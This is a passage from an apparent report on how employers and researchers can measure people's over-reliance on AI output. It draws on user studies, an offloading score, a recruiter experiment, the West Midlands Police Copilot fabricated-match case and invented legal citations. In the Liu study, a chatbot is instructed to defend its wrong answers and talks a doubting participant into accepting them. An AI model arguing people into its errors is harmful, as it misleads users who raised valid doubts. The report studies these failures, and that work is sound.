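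Clover sometimes suggests a line of code that doesn't fit what the student is trying to do, such as one that counts down when the program should count up. A student who accepts the line and leaves it alone fails the check, but one who corrects it immediately after accepting it passes. This rule is sensible because people often paste first and edit afterwards.

The researchers tested Clover on 55 students in a first-year programming course. Those who accepted a larger share of suggestions with Tab failed more of the checks, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean that the students were in the same order on both measures). Students who took longer to react failed somewhat fewer, but that correlation was only −0.26.

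Much of the 0.73 correlation could arise without any difference in checking, so it is a weaker reason to monitor quick acceptance than it looks. If students read nothing and accepted suggestions at random, some of them 10% of the time and others 40%, the first group would accept about 10% of the planted lines and the second about 40%. The correlation would be strong even though nobody had checked anything. A better measure would be the gap between how often each student accepts ordinary suggestions and how often they accept planted ones (*h* − *f* in the terms used above).

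Failing the planted checks was also only weakly related to how well students did on the task (−0.17), possibly because some students caught their mistakes later. Students who reacted quickly tended to run their programs more often, and Hutchison and colleagues suggest that some accepted lines with little thought and then used the tests to check the logic. A tool that recorded only the moment of acceptance would miss this later checking.

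Liu and colleagues recorded more of the process in their 77-person study of planted falsehoods in a quiz, a summary and a trip plan. They logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, deleting and any pause of more than three seconds. Software cut each session into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and sorted them into 154 groups of similar activity. The researchers kept the 54 groups whose link with over-reliance also held in data set aside for testing, and 18 of those had clearly high or low over-reliance. The researchers found five patterns.

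| Behaviour and task | People who over-relied more | People who over-relied less |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip plan) | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Starting work (summary and trip plan) | Didn't show this pattern | Scrolled through the task and paused before using the chatbot |
| Returning to the chatbot (quiz) | Switched between chatbot and task three or four times in ten seconds | Read the answer, then finished the ranking alone |
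| Finding the place to edit (summary) | Scrolled quickly to an obvious spot and copied or pasted a long block | Placed the cursor carefully and made small changes |
| Hesitating (quiz) | Paused for a long time, then wrote and rewrote a question to the chatbot | Didn't show this pattern |

Only nine people showed the hesitation pattern, but it should worry anyone who reads chat logs for signs of checking, because these people would look like sceptics in a log. The quiz asked participants to rank items for survival on the moon or in a desert, and some noticed that the chatbot's ranking looked odd. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" They raised their doubts with the chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to defend its errors, and then accepted its answer. One participant wrote that after a discussion "it convinced me".

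None of the patterns can identify over-reliance by itself. Most appeared in only one task, and each window was given the person's score for the whole task, so the method can't show that the person was over-relying during a given window. Liu and colleagues point out that a 15-minute limit, low motivation or lack of knowledge could produce the same behaviour, and that they have too little data to build a predictive model. If the food distributor's analyst pasted six paragraphs in a minute, she might be accepting the chatbot's answer without checking it, or she might be moving text into a draft that she planned to check that afternoon.

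### Checks that miss the error

People can also check carefully and still miss errors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in another two it failed the automatic checks that participants had to run before submitting their work. In the remaining two, the code passed those checks but had a silent defect that broke one of the task's requirements. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

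Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable result. They fixed 10 of 36 in the first round and, after seeing how their first three solutions had done, 18 of 35 in the second. The share fixed varied by task, from 8% for one defect to 75% for another, so the 39% depends on which defects the researchers chose as well as on the participants.

Most of those who missed a defect had done some checking. The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

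| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond running the required checks | 65 |
| Tested something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 |

The other two fixes came from inspecting and editing the code by hand. The biggest loss was among people whose checks were too general. In 23 tasks, they reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for.

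In one task, participants had to total a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example might not reveal this error, and a sensible test with a cancelled charge might not either. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. In five tasks, people produced evidence like this and didn't realise what it meant.

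Participants had little idea that they had missed anything. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where the defect survived. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when comparing the same person's ratings across tasks. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they caught it. People who generally gave themselves higher ratings weren't reliably more thorough than others. So it may be worth asking the analyst whether she checked this paper more carefully than her last one, but comparing her rating with a colleague's would be a mistake.

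The researchers also tracked participants' gaze with smart glasses and recorded their heart and breathing with a watch. Gaze differed between people who fixed defects and people who didn't. For example, those who fixed them moved their eyes less often. But among the 16 participants who caught one defect and missed one, most of these differences disappeared and one reversed. Heart and breathing measures didn't distinguish success from failure. This evidence gives employers no good reason to put eye-trackers or smartwatches on their staff.

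Ordinary timing was a better indicator of whether people caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone on repairing the code, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking. They also spent 62% of the time without typing when they succeeded, compared with 43% when they failed. These pauses are consistent with reading and thinking, so how busy someone looks may be a poor measure of their attention.

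### How much of the job the tool did

Counting caught errors works for separate answers or commands, but it doesn't describe how much of a whole job someone leaves to AI. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, propose a way to estimate that. Software records a person's screen, mouse and keyboard, and an AI model turns the recording into a list of steps. A model then marks the steps in which the person used AI and, for each, writes out what an average person would have done without it. If *n* is the number of steps the person took and *m* is the estimated number without AI, then

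offloading score = (*m* − *n*) ÷ *m*.

Suppose the analyst writes her board paper in 10 steps and uses the chatbot in three of them. The model estimates that each of the three would have taken four steps by hand. The other seven don't change, so *m* is 7 + 3 × 4 = 19, and her score is (19 − 10) ÷ 19, or 0.47. By this estimate, she avoided nearly half of the work.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 freelance developers who built small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely on tools more when they are short of time, so a valid measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The score was 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group, a difference that chance would produce less than 2% of the time. The share of code that came from AI was also higher in the one-hour group (15.2%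 compared with 5.2%), but with so few people that difference could have been chance. Developers' own ratings of mental effort were almost identical in the two groups.

People with one hour used AI in 17 steps on average, and people with four hours used it in 18. Those with four hours did more steps by themselves, 157 compared with 132, and were less likely to reuse the tool's output directly. An employer that counted only how often people used AI would have missed these differences.

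The main weakness is that nobody observed the human steps, which the model estimated. The analyst's score would be 0.23 if the model had substituted two human steps for each of her three chatbot steps, and 0.68 if it had substituted eight. Human judges found more than 85% of a sample of these estimated steps at least plausible, but two steps and eight steps might both be plausible ways of finding a market figure. Every step also counts equally, whether it takes ten seconds or an hour, and the comparison is with an average person. The score therefore can't show that a particular analyst would have needed twice as long as her colleague.

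A high score isn't evidence of over-reliance either. If the analyst took five more steps, *n* would be 15, *m* would be 24, and her score would fall to 0.375, whether she spent those steps comparing the chatbot's figures with the trade survey or adjusting the fonts.

To test whether the score was linked to a harm, Padmakumar and colleagues asked the developers ten questions about how their own programs worked. People with higher scores did slightly worse, but the correlation was only −0.145, which could easily be due to chance in a group of 40. The researchers then excluded a cluster of about 30% of the users, who had moderate or high scores and understood their code well. Among the rest, the correlation was −0.440.

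Removing the people who don't fit a trend will nearly always strengthen it, so the larger figure needs confirmation from a new study that defines the cluster in advance. The people in the cluster may still really differ from the rest. Five of them said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, and one described going back and forth with it over the planning. They may have been learning from the tool while it did much of the work. But until someone can identify such people without first testing what they understand, an employer can't use a cut-off score to decide who is relying too much on AI.

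### Better tools and less effort

People might also check less because they believe the tool is good. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who were each hired to judge 44 job applications on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter no AI, a practically perfect AI, or one that was right about 85% or 75% of the time, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The main results come from the last 32 applications, after recruiters had practised and received feedback.

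Recruiters followed the 85% AI's recommendation 74% of the time and the 75% AI's recommendation 53% of the time. Recruiters without AI and those with the 85% AI spent roughly 20 seconds on each application, while those with the 75% AI spent about 10 seconds more. How often they clicked to open parts of an application didn't differ significantly, so the extra time is the main evidence of extra effort.

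Dell'Acqua's explanation is similar to the cost standard. In his model, making an effort costs a recruiter *C* and guarantees the right decision. The effort is worth making only if, given the AI's signal, the chance that the candidate is good is between *C* and 1 − *C*. If *C* is 0.2, a recruiter will look closely at a candidate with a 60% chance of being good, but not at one with a 90% chance. With a more accurate AI, more candidates have a chance close to 0 or 100%, so recruiters examine fewer of them and miss some of the AI's remaining mistakes, which can make decisions worse overall.

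HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes the results as "clear and striking" and says that recruiters with the weaker AI outperformed those with the better one. Dell'Acqua's tables support a more cautious claim. Recruiters made the right decision about 72% of the time without AI, 74% with the better AI and 75% with the weaker one. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be chance (the p-value was about 0.5). On a ten-point measure that also took account of recruiters' confidence, the group with the weaker AI did better, but the result was borderline (the p-value was 0.05 or 0.06, depending on what else the analysis adjusted for).

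Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the experiment, points out that the better AI alone was right 85% of the time, so recruiters who used it lost about 11 percentage points of accuracy by overruling it. The weaker AI alone was right 75% of the time, about as often as the recruiters who spent an extra 10 seconds on every application. Collins concludes that for a simple prediction task like this, the employer should remove the recruiters.

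That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because real recruiters judge more than mathematics. But Collins is right that more checking didn't produce better decisions here. In the model, effort guarantees the right answer, but recruiters working without AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Those who checked the AI's recommendations were poor at telling good ones from bad. The recruiters with the better AI looked "asleep at the wheel", but on balance they relied on it too little. Someone who measured only time and effort could easily conclude that they relied on it too much.

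Collins also points out that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters read that the better one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". They may have responded to this wording. That would be useful for employers to know, because a tool's description is far easier to change than its accuracy.

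### People who trust the tool and still check

The recruiters' behaviour fits the usual view that the more people trust a system, the less they check it. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, argues that everyday chatbot use is different. Someone may check facts routinely, as a writer proofreads, without particularly doubting the source.

In a survey of 153 frequent chatbot users, about two thirds agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it, and just over a third agreed that they generally trust its answers. The correlation between the two responses was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). Several people also described double-checking in their own words. One usually trusted the chatbot's response when it had all the necessary data, but always checked it anyway.

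The survey makes a strong link between trust and checking unlikely in this group, but doesn't rule out a weak one. Pyae measured each with a single question, and random error in single questions tends to push correlations towards zero. When Pyae left out five people who gave the same answer to every scaled question, the correlation moved to −0.12. Most respondents were students, over half were under 25, and many studied computing or engineering. More importantly, the survey measured whether people say they check, not how well they check, and participants in the silent-defect study were confident about work they had checked badly.

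Pyae's survey and Dell'Acqua's recruiter experiment can both be right, because Pyae compared people with one another, while Dell'Acqua changed the tool that similar people were using. A careful accountant may check more than a careless one at every level of trust, and both may check less after a year without finding a mistake. One of the 12 regular AI users Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described examining a system's work at first and then becoming "mindless" once it was clearly doing a good job.

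### Signals that need no right answer

An employer can collect several of these signals during ordinary work without knowing whether the AI was right. They include how long someone took to use an answer after it appeared, whether they edited it, whether they opened a source before using it, and what they tested if the output was a program or a spreadsheet. The offloading score can also be calculated without knowing the right answer, but it requires recording everything on the person's screen, which is hard to justify for such an uncertain estimate.

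These signals are better evidence that no check took place than that one did. If the purchasing clerk uses the summary of a 30-page contract 15 seconds after it appears and never opens the contract, she can't have compared the two unless she had already read a paper copy, which somebody should rule out first. If she keeps the contract open for ten minutes, she may have checked it thoroughly, checked the wrong clause or taken a phone call.

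Comparing each person with their own usual behaviour on similar work is fairer than setting one limit for everybody. An experienced clerk may find the penalty clause in 40 seconds, while a new one needs five minutes. Unusual measurements are most useful for choosing which pieces of work to examine by hand. If managers turned reading time into a target, staff would quickly learn to leave documents open without reading them.

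### Planting errors safely

An employer can measure how many errors people catch only if it knows what the errors are, and planting errors in live work raises problems that a laboratory can largely avoid. Hutchison and colleagues didn't tell students that Clover would make deliberate mistakes, because a warning would have defeated the purpose. Their university's ethics board had approved the study, the students had volunteered, and those who declined could earn the same course credit by doing the assignment without Clover. Employees can't refuse as easily, and most employers have no ethics board.

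An employer should therefore ask someone outside the team's management to review the plan, and tell staff that some AI answers over the next few months will contain deliberate errors. It needn't say which ones. Staff should be able to decline to take part without giving a reason. The announcement will probably make people check more for a while, so the result is likely to overstate how much they normally check, but telling them is still better than deceiving them. The promise not to discipline anyone should also cover missed planted errors, and the employer should show each person what they missed soon afterwards.

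Anthropic's test changed only the text that testers saw, so approving the dangerous command never ran anything dangerous. The same precaution in an office means planting errors in copies of documents, or in drafts that somebody can stop before anyone acts on them. If the food distributor plants a false market figure in the analyst's draft, the person who planted it needs to hold the paper back from the board until the figure is removed. They also need a list of every planted error, because people may copy one into other documents, as the purchasing clerk might by putting one false delivery date into thirty orders. Live payments, medical doses and anything sent automatically to customers are unsuitable for planted errors, and a rehearsal with old cases would be better.

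The planted errors should resemble mistakes the tool has really made, and the employer's own rules should require a check that would find them. They should range from easy to hard, since a single error shows little: nearly everybody missed one silent defect, but only a quarter of participants missed another. The errors should also be placed at random, with ordinary work between them. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but people may be most alert straight after seeing an error. The employer should also record how often people reject correct answers, because otherwise someone who rejects everything will get a perfect score.

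Small numbers limit what an employer can conclude about individuals. Suppose 12 analysts each see three planted errors and together catch 18 of the 36. The team's catch rate is 50%, with a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points. Even if all the analysts were equally careful and each had a 50% chance of catching any given error, one or two would probably miss all three by chance.

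## Tracing unchecked AI output in finished documents

An auditor can check documents that have already gone out, which planted errors can't test. If the food distributor's board received the cold-storage paper a month ago, the auditor can still look up the £3.4 billion figure, and do the same for every other paper the analysts sent that year. Any errors found are real ones, made when nobody was being studied. But the auditor can't see the errors the analysts caught before sending a paper, and often can't tell where the remaining ones came from.

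### What unchecked output leaves behind

An invented source is the most useful trace. Anyone who looked it up would have failed to find it, so its presence in a finished document is strong evidence that nobody checked it. It is weaker evidence that AI was involved. National Magazine (2026), a Canadian legal publication, reports that courts and tribunals in Canada flagged at least 249 fictitious case citations in 138 decisions between January 2024 and 13 April 2026. In 102 of those decisions, the court or tribunal found or presumed that AI had produced the fake cases. AI may well explain many of the other 36, but people can also garble a citation or copy one from a colleague's old document.

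An auditor takes longer to find that a real source doesn't support a claim, because they have to read the source. A fact that matches no record is easier to spot if a complete record exists. League tables and company registers are close to complete, but a trade survey may leave out small firms, so a figure that differs from the survey's isn't necessarily wrong.

People sometimes paste a chatbot's remarks to them into a document, such as "Certainly, here is a more formal version". A remark like this is nearly conclusive evidence that AI produced some of the text and that nobody read that line carefully. It is only weak evidence of errors in the surrounding facts, which could all be right. Because these remarks are easy to delete, their absence is very little evidence that the text was written without AI or checked carefully.

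### Comparing the final text with the AI's draft

If the employer has kept the chatbot's answers, an auditor can also measure how much of their text ended up in the finished document. A common method splits an answer and the document into overlapping sequences of a few words, then calculates the share of the document's sequences that also appear in the answer.

Suppose the chatbot wrote, "The national cold-storage market is worth £3.4 billion and is growing at about 6% a year." That sentence has 16 words and so 14 three-word sequences. The table compares it with three sentences that the analyst might have put in her paper.

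| Sentence in the board paper | Sequences also in the draft | Is the market size right? |
|---|---|---|
| The national cold-storage market is worth £3.4 billion and is growing at about 6% a year. | 14 of 14 (100%) | No |
| The national cold-storage market is worth £2.1 billion and is growing at about 6% a year. | 11 of 14 (79%) | Yes |
| Cold storage is a £3.4 billion national market, expanding by roughly 6% annually. | 0 of 11 (0%) | No |

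The analyst who looked up the figure and corrected it scores 79%, while the one who reworded the sentence but kept the false figure scores zero, the same as if she had never used the chatbot.

Other measures have similar problems. Edit distance is the smallest number of words someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The corrected sentence is only one edit away from the draft, so it looks almost untouched. A third method turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, as Clio does with chats, and measures how close the lists are. It would probably rate the reworded sentence as a near copy, but it would also rate the corrected sentence as very close to the draft, because £2.1 billion and £3.4 billion mean similar things in that position.

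None of these measures can distinguish an analyst who checked a sentence before keeping it from one who kept it without reading it. They also can't show who wrote the words first. If an analyst gave the chatbot her own paragraph and asked it to fix the spelling, its output would match her document almost perfectly, even though the ideas were all hers. The output and the document may also match because both quote the same trade survey.

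Comparing only the parts that can be wrong would be more useful than measuring overall similarity. The auditor could list every figure, name, date and source in the chatbot's answer, see which ones went into the board paper unchanged, and look those up.

### A football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no visiting supporters in the ground. Three weeks earlier, the city's multi-agency safety advisory group for public events had followed a West Midlands Police recommendation and advised that visiting supporters get no tickets.

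In a later written report to the group, the force stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. The two clubs have never played each other. Lord Mann, the government's independent adviser on antisemitism, told MPs on 1 December that West Ham had played the Greek club Olympiacos on the date in the report, according to UK Parliament's transcript. Maccabi's last UK match had been at Chelsea, and he had attended it.

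The false match came from Microsoft Copilot. Craig Guildford (2026), the force's chief constable at the time, described the path it took in a letter to the MPs. British police forces run such events with a gold commander who sets the strategy, a silver commander who makes the tactical plan, and bronze commanders who carry it out. The table's last column lists checks that could have caught the error.

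| Date in 2025 | Where the claim went | A check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September | The force's intelligence manager used Copilot to research Maccabi's last match in the UK, and the silver commander received the result by email | Looking at either club's results for that date |
| After 5 September | The silver commander noted it in his plan | Asking where it came from |
| 17 September | The intelligence manager briefed it to the first gold meeting | Asking London's police how the match had gone |
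| 23 October | It went into the written report for the safety advisory group | Putting the report through the force's intelligence unit |
| 24 October | The group met to consider the report | Comparing the report with public records |

Guildford told MPs that an officer had first searched a national football policing system and found nothing about Maccabi. *Football Policing* (2026), the Home Affairs Committee's transcript of a hearing on 6 January, also records the national lead for football policing confirming that the system held no information on Maccabi's matches in Britain, because nobody had recorded any incidents at them. The system therefore had no entry for either the real match at Chelsea or the nonexistent one at West Ham. An empty result could mean a quiet match or no match, and only a list of fixtures could show which.

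When an MP asked why nobody had contacted the Metropolitan Police about the West Ham match, Guildford replied that he believed the information was irrelevant. Many unchecked facts may get into reports this way. A detail can seem too minor to be worth a phone call but still be included, and readers may assume somebody has verified it.

The last two checks should have been the strictest. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Sir Andy Cooke (2026), who led the police inspectorate, reported its preliminary findings that not all the material in the written report had passed through the force's dedicated intelligence structure, and that the bronze commander for intelligence had no part in preparing it. The safety advisory group's chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The Home Affairs Committee's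 *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) later concluded that the group hadn't challenged the police enough, even though the events described were a matter of public record.

### Did the false match cause the ban?

The match cited in the written report probably did not cause the ban by itself. The group advised the ban on 16 October and received the report eight days later. Cooke reviewed recordings of the police's spoken briefings on 7 and 16 October, and found that the one on 16 October, when the group confirmed its advice, contained none of the report's additional errors. When the gold meeting heard about the match in September, the force was still planning to let Maccabi's supporters attend. It changed its mind after an officer spoke on 1 October to Dutch commanders who had policed violent disorder around Maccabi's 2024 match against Ajax in Amsterdam. The force also had intelligence that some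 people in Birmingham were planning to arm themselves.

Copilot may still have influenced the decision in another way. The Home Affairs Committee says it has seen confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. The gold commander put some AI-derived information in a letter to the group on 10 October, six days before the decision. The committee doesn't specify which of the letter's claims came from Copilot, so outsiders can't judge how much those claims mattered. Cooke had linked only the West Ham match to Copilot, but he thought the commanders would have had the inaccuracies in the force's documents in mind when they recommended the ban.

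The Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates complaints about the police in England and Wales, says the briefing presented on 24 October "underpinned" the decision to ban the fans (IOPC, 2026). That doesn't fit the inspectorate's dates unless it means the group's decision to keep the ban. The briefing could have affected that decision, because the chair had described the 24 October meeting as a completely fresh look at the question.

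### Three explanations for one error

Nobody disputed that the match was false once someone had checked the fixtures, but finding out where it came from took much longer. When an MP asked on 1 December whether the force had done an AI search, Guildford answered, "No, not at all," and blamed "social media scraping". On 6 January he told the committee, "We do not use AI," and said an officer had found the match through Google.

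Meanwhile, another member of the force had told the inspectorate that the match came from Copilot and was "an AI hallucination". Guildford wrote that he learned this on 9 January, and he apologised to the committee. The committee concluded that he had not misled it intentionally, because nobody had told him before the hearing, though others in the force knew by then. It still criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" after MPs had asked him about AI in December.

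All three explanations fit the sentence in the report. An auditor can therefore tell from a document that a claim is false, but usually needs a usage log or a truthful witness to show that AI produced it. The force's poor record-keeping made this harder. For example, the officer who spoke to the Dutch commanders had thrown away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email.

It is also unclear which rules the intelligence manager was working under. On 17 September, the false match reached the gold meeting. That same day, according to ethics panel minutes reported by The JC, a Jewish newspaper, a senior officer told the panel that the force had already written a policy on who could use Copilot and for what. The Home Affairs Committee later saw evidence suggesting that this use of Copilot was unauthorised. Both could be true, since a policy may not cover every search or person.

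### Confirmation bias

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report, and most of the others exaggerated the threat from Maccabi's supporters. The force wrote that the supporters had thrown "innocent members of the public into the river". Dutch police told inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had been thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The force also wrote that 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, but Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200.

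Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, had influenced the force's assessment, and the committee agreed. Confirmation bias can combine with automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestions, because someone who already expects trouble has little reason to question an AI answer that describes it. The West Ham match doesn't fit this pattern very well and is better explained by a simple failure to check, because a past fixture with no reported trouble is hardly evidence that the visitors are dangerous.

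At least one of the errors didn't come from Copilot. Guildford described the figure of 5,000 officers as a "professional assumption" by the silver commander. In January 2026 the acting chief constable stopped the force using Copilot "until further notice", The JC reported, but that wouldn't prevent an officer from recording a guess as fact.

By 26 August 2026, the IOPC was investigating Guildford, three other officers and a staff member. The staff member is alleged to have taken inaccurate information from AI searches and done nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC had reached no findings and noted that an investigation doesn't necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings.

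### Invented citations in court

The West Midlands error came to light because MPs held an inquiry. Courts find unchecked AI output much more often, because the other side has good reason to look up every case a lawyer cites.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of these decisions. He includes a decision only if it does more than mention AI use in passing, and usually only if the court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. He also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he calls a judgement call. The database records fabricated cases, false quotations and misrepresented real cases.

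Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. The total had reached 1,398 by early May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, according to Vaquill, which sells legal data and downloaded the database on 12 October.

Of those 2,184 decisions, 1,492 were in the United States. In 885 of the American cases, the person who relied on the material was representing themselves, and 587 involved a lawyer. The database usually doesn't identify the tool, listing it as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 lawyers' cases. ChatGPT is the tool named most often, but roughly 30 to 40 cases name a product sold to lawyers.

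Judges miss some invented citations. Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI in *Payne v. State*, which the Supreme Court of Georgia decided on 5 May 2026. The case involved two fabricated citations and two misrepresented cases. The court threw out the trial court's order, sent the case back, and imposed a six-month suspension from appearing before it. Two weeks earlier, a Quebec court had annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that didn't exist. In both cases, as in Birmingham, the invented material had entered an official document that other people would act on.

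Deleting a fake citation can leave the unsupported claim in place. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that Vaquill summarises, lawyers removed the fake cases but kept the statements of law that those cases were meant to support. The court called this a coverup rather than a correction. An auditor who finds an invented source in a board paper should also check the sentence it supported and any conclusion based on it.

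How lawyers respond afterwards also affects the penalty. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided on 3 June 2026, a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court said a lighter penalty might have been enough if they had admitted using AI and apologised when they tried to correct their filing.

In *Gharavi v. Google*, the court imposed no penalty for a false citation because the conduct was neither reckless nor in bad faith. It attributed the error to reliance on Bloomberg Law, an established legal research service. By the strictest standard described earlier, this was still over-reliance, because the person accepted wrong output.

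### Why a count is not a rate

The number of American cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and reached 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. It is tempting to conclude that lawyers are getting more careless, but the figures can't show that. The number of recorded cases depends on three other numbers:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with an invented citation × share of those that a court notices and writes about.

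Only the number of recorded cases is known. Suppose lawyers submit 100,000 AI-assisted filings in one year, 1% contain an invented citation, and courts catch and record 2% of those. That makes 20 recorded cases. The next year, lawyers submit 400,000 such filings but check them better, so only 0.5% contain an invented citation. Courts are also more alert, and they catch and record 10% of those. That makes 200 recorded cases, ten times as many, although the share of bad filings has halved.

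Lawyers could equally be checking less. The database is strong evidence that invented citations keep reaching courts despite years of publicity and warnings, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a given filing is to contain one.

The same gap makes it hard to know who is most at risk. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, examined 114 American cases and found that they overwhelmingly involved lawyers working alone or in small firms. Large firms may have more people to check citations, or may be better at correcting errors before a judge sees them. Small firms might also submit more filings in the courts where people look for fakes. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know how many filings each kind of firm submits and have a way to find the errors that courts missed.

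Researchers can measure the true error rate by deciding in advance what to check and then checking all of it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% even in legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering. Those rates apply to the tools' answers, though, and a lawyer who opens every cited case would keep most of the errors out of court.

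An employer can do something similar with its own documents. The food distributor could pick 200 finished papers at random and look up every source and figure in them. If six papers contained an invented source, the rate in the sample would be 3%, and the rate for all its papers would probably lie between about 1% and 6%. If none did, the rate for all its papers could still be as high as about 1.5%. Picking papers that already look suspicious would find more errors for the same effort, but the company couldn't use the results to estimate how common errors are in all its papers, and Charlotin's database has the same limitation.

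### AI text in scientific papers and reviews

Researchers have estimated how common AI text is in science by examining whole collections of texts rather than counting only the cases that someone caught. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 15 million abstracts published between 2010 and 2024. It used earlier years to predict how often each word would appear in 2024, then looked for words that appeared much more often than predicted.

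If a word is expected in 1% of abstracts but appears in 5%, something new has affected at least 4% of them. Applying this method to a combination of words that language models tend to overuse, such as "delves", gives an estimate that at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts had been through a language model. This is a minimum because AI text often contains none of those words. The main weakness is that people may have picked up the same words from reading AI text, which would make the estimate too high.

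*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) applied a related method to peer reviews, in which scientists assess each other's papers. It measured word frequencies in text known to be human and text known to be AI-written, then calculated which mixture of the two best matched the reviews for several AI conferences. It estimated that a language model had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline, which fits the offloading study's evidence that people leave more to AI when short of time. These figures cover roughly the first two years after ChatGPT's release, and today's are probably higher.

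Neither method can identify which abstract or review came from AI. To find out, editors often use detectors, programs that judge a single text by its style. Like the model that labelled the food distributor's chats, a detector can produce mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare, even if it wrongly flags only 1% of human texts.

Suppose a journal runs such a detector on 10,000 reviews, and it catches 90% of those that AI wrote. If AI wrote 50 of the reviews, the detector will flag 45 of them and about 100 of the 9,950 that people wrote, so about 31% of its flags will be right. If AI wrote 2,000, it will flag 1,800 of them and 80 of the 8,000 that people wrote, so about 96% of its flags will be right.

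The 1% false-positive rate may also be wrong for the journal's own reviewers, for example if many of them write in a second language or follow a template. The journal can test this by running the detector on its reviews from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Nearly every flag will be a mistake, so the share flagged is a fair estimate of the detector's actual rate, provided the template and the mix of reviewers haven't changed much since.

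Even when a detector correctly flags a peer review as AI-written, the flag is weak evidence of over-reliance. One reviewer might spend a day on a paper, write rough notes in Portuguese and have a chatbot turn them into English. Another might upload the paper and submit the chatbot's opinion without reading the paper or the opinion. A detector could flag both reviews. To tell them apart, the editor would have to compare each review with the paper and check whether it criticises an experiment the paper doesn't contain.

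## Testing for dependence when the tool is taken away

To find out whether the analyst depends on the chatbot, someone has to see how she works without it. They should then compare that with how she works with it and how she worked before she ever used it. An auditor can't tell from a finished board paper whether she could have written it alone, and a high offloading score shows only that she left much of the work to AI.

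### Lost help and lost skill

Suppose four analysts at the food distributor each write a short market paper at three points: before they get the chatbot, after a year of using it, and soon afterwards with it switched off. An expert marks the papers out of 100 without knowing when the analysts wrote them.

| Analyst | Before the chatbot | With it | Switched off | Gain from the tool (with − before) | Skill lost (before − off) | Total drop (with − off) |
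|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 45 | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 70 | 20 | −10 | 10 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 45 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

All four analysts do worse when the chatbot is taken away. A has lost only its help, and her own skill is unchanged. B has lost skill too, while C has learned something from the chatbot and kept it. D's total drop is smaller than A's, but she is the bigger worry, because the chatbot never improved her papers and she has got worse at writing them alone. An employer who measured only the total drop would wrongly worry more about A.

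Most employers will have no scores from before the tool arrived. They can instead use scores from a similar team that never had the chatbot, which also show how much people improve with a year of ordinary experience. If analysts without the chatbot improved from 60 to 66 over the year, then A's unchanged 60 means she missed out on six points of learning.

The papers have to be equally hard, and the chatbot has to stay off for long enough. If it is off for only one morning, an analyst can wait until the afternoon to do the work. She may also be slow on the first day because her routine has changed, so a test lasting a week would show whether her old speed comes back.

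### The Polish colonoscopy study

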